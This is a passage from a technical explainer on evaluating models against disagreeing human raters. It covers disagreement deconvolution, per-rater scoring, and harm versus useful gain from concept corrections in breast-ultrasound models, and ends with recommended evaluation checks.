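The model has improved by 12 points when measured against the majority vote. Ten of those points come from disputed comments on which the model switched from the strict answer to the broad one. The other two come from the 80 comments that everyone labels the same way, and a gain that small could easily be luck. The model now agrees with the strict rater on eight fewer comments.

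Average agreement across the three raters hides this loss because it rises from 79.3% to 84.7%. A model that gives one answer per comment can average at most 93.3% agreement, and only by matching the broad raters every time.

The strict rater's loss doesn't prove that the correction failed. If the platform openly chose the broad definition, it intended the change on the disputed comments. But people who hold the strict definition should be able to see what they lost through that choice.

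### Separating opinions from slips

Some of the strict rater's answers might be slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) allow for this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* by scoring a model against each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same case many times without remembering earlier answers.

The method starts with people who saw the same case twice. If each answer to a yes-or-no question departs from the primary label with probability p, two answers from one person differ with probability

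r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The method then adjusts the share s of people who gave a label:

s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

In Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, annotators changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments that split people about 60 to 40. That makes p about 0.176. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the estimated share who hold that as a stable opinion is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 65%. Negative results are set to zero. The last step is to draw a new set of test labels from the adjusted shares and score the model against them.

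Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer and so would get a perfect score on an ordinary test.

| Task | Score against individual answers | Score after removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of climate articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
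| Objects in small photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On the toxicity task, the imaginary model matched only 49.4% of the stable opinions that a comment was toxic. It missed the rest because the majority had outvoted the people who held them. A real toxicity model had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against stable opinions. That model is old, but annotators would still disagree in the same way if a better one were tested.

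Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary model's scores as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true for accuracy but not for AUC, because a model that predicts what share of people would object can rank comments more finely than one that outputs only yes or no.

The method removes only part of the noise. In 2,662 instances, an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times, so the team could use that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Using one answer per person, the method closed about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single answers and accuracy measured on those primary labels.

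If nobody judged a case twice, the method can estimate p by predicting each person's answers from those of similar people and counting the errors. For adult content, this gave 0.226, while repeated judgements gave 0.054. Estimating p this way counts an opinion that only one person holds as noise, so it could erase a lone expert's definition.

Even with repeated judgements, the method uses one value of p for all comments with a similar level of disagreement. It therefore discounts a consistent rater's dissent as much as a careless rater's. With p at 0.1, the strict opinion's share of the disputed comments falls from 33% to 29%, even if the strict rater is perfectly consistent. A team that cares about a particular definition should measure each rater's consistency separately.

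### Scores for each rater

Later work has moved towards keeping raters apart. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that evaluation should capture the sources of disagreement instead of trying to minimize it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems predict each annotator's own answer. For yes-or-no labels, the error on a case with a annotators is

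error = (1/a) Σ |tₖ − pₖ|

where tₖ is annotator k's answer and pₖ the system's prediction of it. On a disputed comment, a system that predicts "yes" for all three raters has an error of 1/3, while one that also foresees the strict rater's "no" has an error of zero.

Averaging these errors over all labels gives more weight to raters who labelled more comments. A rater who labelled 1,000 comments counts 20 times as much as one who labelled 50. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) avoids this by computing a score for each rater and then averaging the scores.

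Even a high score for one rater can hide a failure. A system that copied the majority would predict 80% of the strict rater's labels correctly but get every label wrong where that rater disagrees with the majority. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes newer measures that test whether a system's predictions preserve the pattern of who agrees with whom.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual raters' labels on 46 datasets. Within each dataset, the methods did worse on raters who disagreed more with the others, and these are the raters a team would most want to predict. On a scale from 0 to 4, each additional standard deviation of disagreement went with about 0.4 more squared error. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no reliable difference.

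Part of this result may be unavoidable, since careless raters disagree more and are harder to predict. But it is still a reason to test a correction on real labels from dissenting experts rather than on a model's predictions of those labels.

Medical evaluations have the same problem. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that forcing each case into one definite label biases tests against models that express uncertainty, and recommends versions of AUC that accept soft labels. These scores don't show which experts a correction helped.

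### Harm and useful gain

In medicine, researchers can check a correction against the scan's diagnosis as well as against raters' judgments. A radiologist who corrects a lesion's margin expects the model's diagnosis to improve, but it sometimes gets worse. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to limit the damage from corrections. Lai and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether such training makes corrections more useful.

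They measured each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true diagnosis, so lower is better. Harm, H, is the average rise in loss across corrections, counting any fall as zero. Useful gain, G, is the average fall, counting any rise as zero. Therefore

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose a model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 60% for each of two patients. Correcting a concept raises the probability to 80% for one patient and lowers it to 50% for the other. A second model makes the same initial predictions, but corrections change its log-odds half as much.

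| | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.458 |
| Half response | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.470 |

The second model does less than half the harm, but its corrected diagnoses are worse. A model can also cause less harm because its initial predictions are worse. A third model that began at 50% for both patients and ended at the same 80% and 50% would cause zero harm, although its corrected predictions would be no better than the first model's.

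Lai and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound images from a private hospital collection and two public ones, BUSI647 and BUS-BRA. Their models predict six concepts, including shape, margin and calcifications, and then whether the lesion is malignant. One training method minimizes the average loss over the possible corrections of an image, and the other minimizes the loss under the worst of them.

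They trained both kinds of model on each source alone, each pair of sources, and all three together, and tested every model on all three sources. This gave 21 comparisons. To isolate the response to corrections, they started both kinds of model from the average-case model's initial predictions, then added each model's own response to the corrections. They corrected every combination of one to five of the six concepts.

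Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, and in all 21 it lost more useful gain than it saved in harm. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same single source:

| Source | Harm avoided | Useful gain lost | Net rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

A rise of 0.034 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the true diagnosis falls by about 3% of its value.

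Choosing between finished models by harm had a similar drawback. The team corrected two concepts per case and picked either the model with less harm or the one with the lower loss. On BUS-BRA, with the simplest readout, correcting the low-harm model turned 2.6 fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones per 100 cases than correcting the lower-loss model. It also turned 0.7 fewer right diagnoses into wrong ones, but this didn't make up for the difference.

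Lai and colleagues tested whether the models differed only in the size of their responses by rescaling the responses to do equal harm on calibration data from the two public sources. With the simplest readout, average-case training usually kept an advantage, so size didn't fully explain the differences. With a more complex readout, most of the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

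The explanation was simpler on the CUB bird photographs, where the researchers tested a penalty on corrections that raise the loss. From a fixed start, the penalty reduced the harm from correcting one concept to 8.5% of its original level and the useful gain to 9.3%. Shrinking the unpenalized model's response gave nearly the same results on average. When they trained whole models with the penalty, harm fell but the loss rose in all 80 sets of concepts they tried. The loss rose almost entirely because the uncorrected predictions were worse.

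The equation holds for any model, so other teams can rely on the audit. The evidence against worst-case training is weaker. The 21 comparisons share images and models, and some individual training runs showed the opposite result. The models also predicted concepts poorly. On BUS-BRA, they got the exact margin description right 27% of the time, while always guessing the most common one would have been right 60% of the time. Worst-case training was clearly harmful on balance only for images where the models predicted many concepts wrongly.

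The result also depends on the shared starting point. On BUS-BRA with the more complex readout, the ranking reversed when the comparison matched harm and started from the worst-case model's predictions. In a separate test on 146 reserved cases, average-case training had a slightly lower loss, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What the ultrasound labels leave out

All these corrections set the concept to its "true" value, which people assigned. A breast radiologist and a breast sonographer, with eight and nine years of experience, labelled the images independently, using the same written rules and without seeing the diagnosis. A senior reader with 16 years of experience settled every disagreement. The adjudication was careful, but each image carries only the final label, and Lai and colleagues plan to release only that label.

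The final labels can't show whether a correction would have helped both readers. Suppose the two disagree about the margin in 20 of 100 images, and the senior reader sides with the radiologist in 18 of those. The radiologist's entries would match the final label in 98 images and the sonographer's in 82. The audit uses the final label for every correction, so its results would describe the radiologist much better than the sonographer.

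On a disputed image, whether a correction counts as gain or harm depends on which reader makes it. As with the two overrides of the lung nodule, opposite entries for a yes-or-no concept move a linear model's log-odds in opposite directions, so one brings the prediction closer to the true diagnosis (gain) and the other moves it further away (harm). The audit records only the correction that matches the senior reader's decision.

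With the readers' original labels, the team could calculate harm and gain separately for each reader. Because the diagnosis doesn't depend on either reader's definition of a margin, the results could show whose definition leads to better diagnoses. They would also show whether worst-case training protects patients when a reader disagrees with the final label, a situation where limiting harm might be worth some lost gain. One label per image isn't enough to answer either question, to calculate the readers' kappa for each concept, or to apply Gordon and colleagues' method, which needs several opinions per case.

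### Checks to run

A dataset should keep every rater's labels, with a code for each rater, the date, and any repeated judgements. The public data used in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) lacked these codes. Three dermatologists had judged each of 318 usable cases, but the data combined their diagnoses in one list. Dolphin and Knowles could work out who had made which diagnosis in only 78 cases, and those were harder than the rest.

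Some raters, as well as some cases, should be held out when building the correction. The held-out group should include someone from each known school, because testing a broad definition on another broad rater gives little information about strict raters. Held-out raters also provide a human benchmark. Dolphin and Knowles removed one dermatologist at a time and scored both that person and three inexpensive AI models against the other two. The best model's first diagnosis matched the pair's combined first choice 29.1% of the time, which would look like a failure without the comparison to the dermatologist's 28.6%.

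In the toxicity example, each broad rater agrees with the strict rater on 80 of 100 comments. The model agreed with the strict rater on 82 comments before the correction and 74 after it. The corrected model therefore matches the strict rater less often than a colleague who uses the broad definition does.

A team should compare the correction with random directions of the same length, because in the previous section's triage experiment, changing random concepts did about as well as changing the chosen ones. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome, "social" events, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The chosen direction still did clearly better, but a single random direction is a weak control, so a team should try several.

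The random directions also need the same tuning as the real one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steer well at a fixed strength but can do so when the strength adapts to the context. The team should also check how far other concepts' scores move. When Gangloff steered texts about a narrow mathematical concept towards a broader one, other concepts' scores often moved further than the broader concept's, whose median rank was 17th to 48th of 136.

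Report disputed cases separately, because a model can do badly in either group. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, split their results by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. On photographs taken by clinicians, the accuracy of the first three diagnoses was:

| Panel | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
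| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two of three agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The AI did worse than the dermatologists only on cases the panel found easy. A team with these results should fix the errors on easy cases before deciding whose definition to use on the others. A report on a concept correction should also give each rater's agreement with the model on the disputed cases before and after the correction.

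The last step is to record the governing definition, who chose it and why, along with examples from either side of the boundary. For the toxicity model, the team might note that the forum's moderators chose the broad definition, that it covers friendly swearing, and that agreement with the strict rater fell from 82 to 74 as a result. If the moderators later change the definition, the team can use the saved labels to check the model against the new one.
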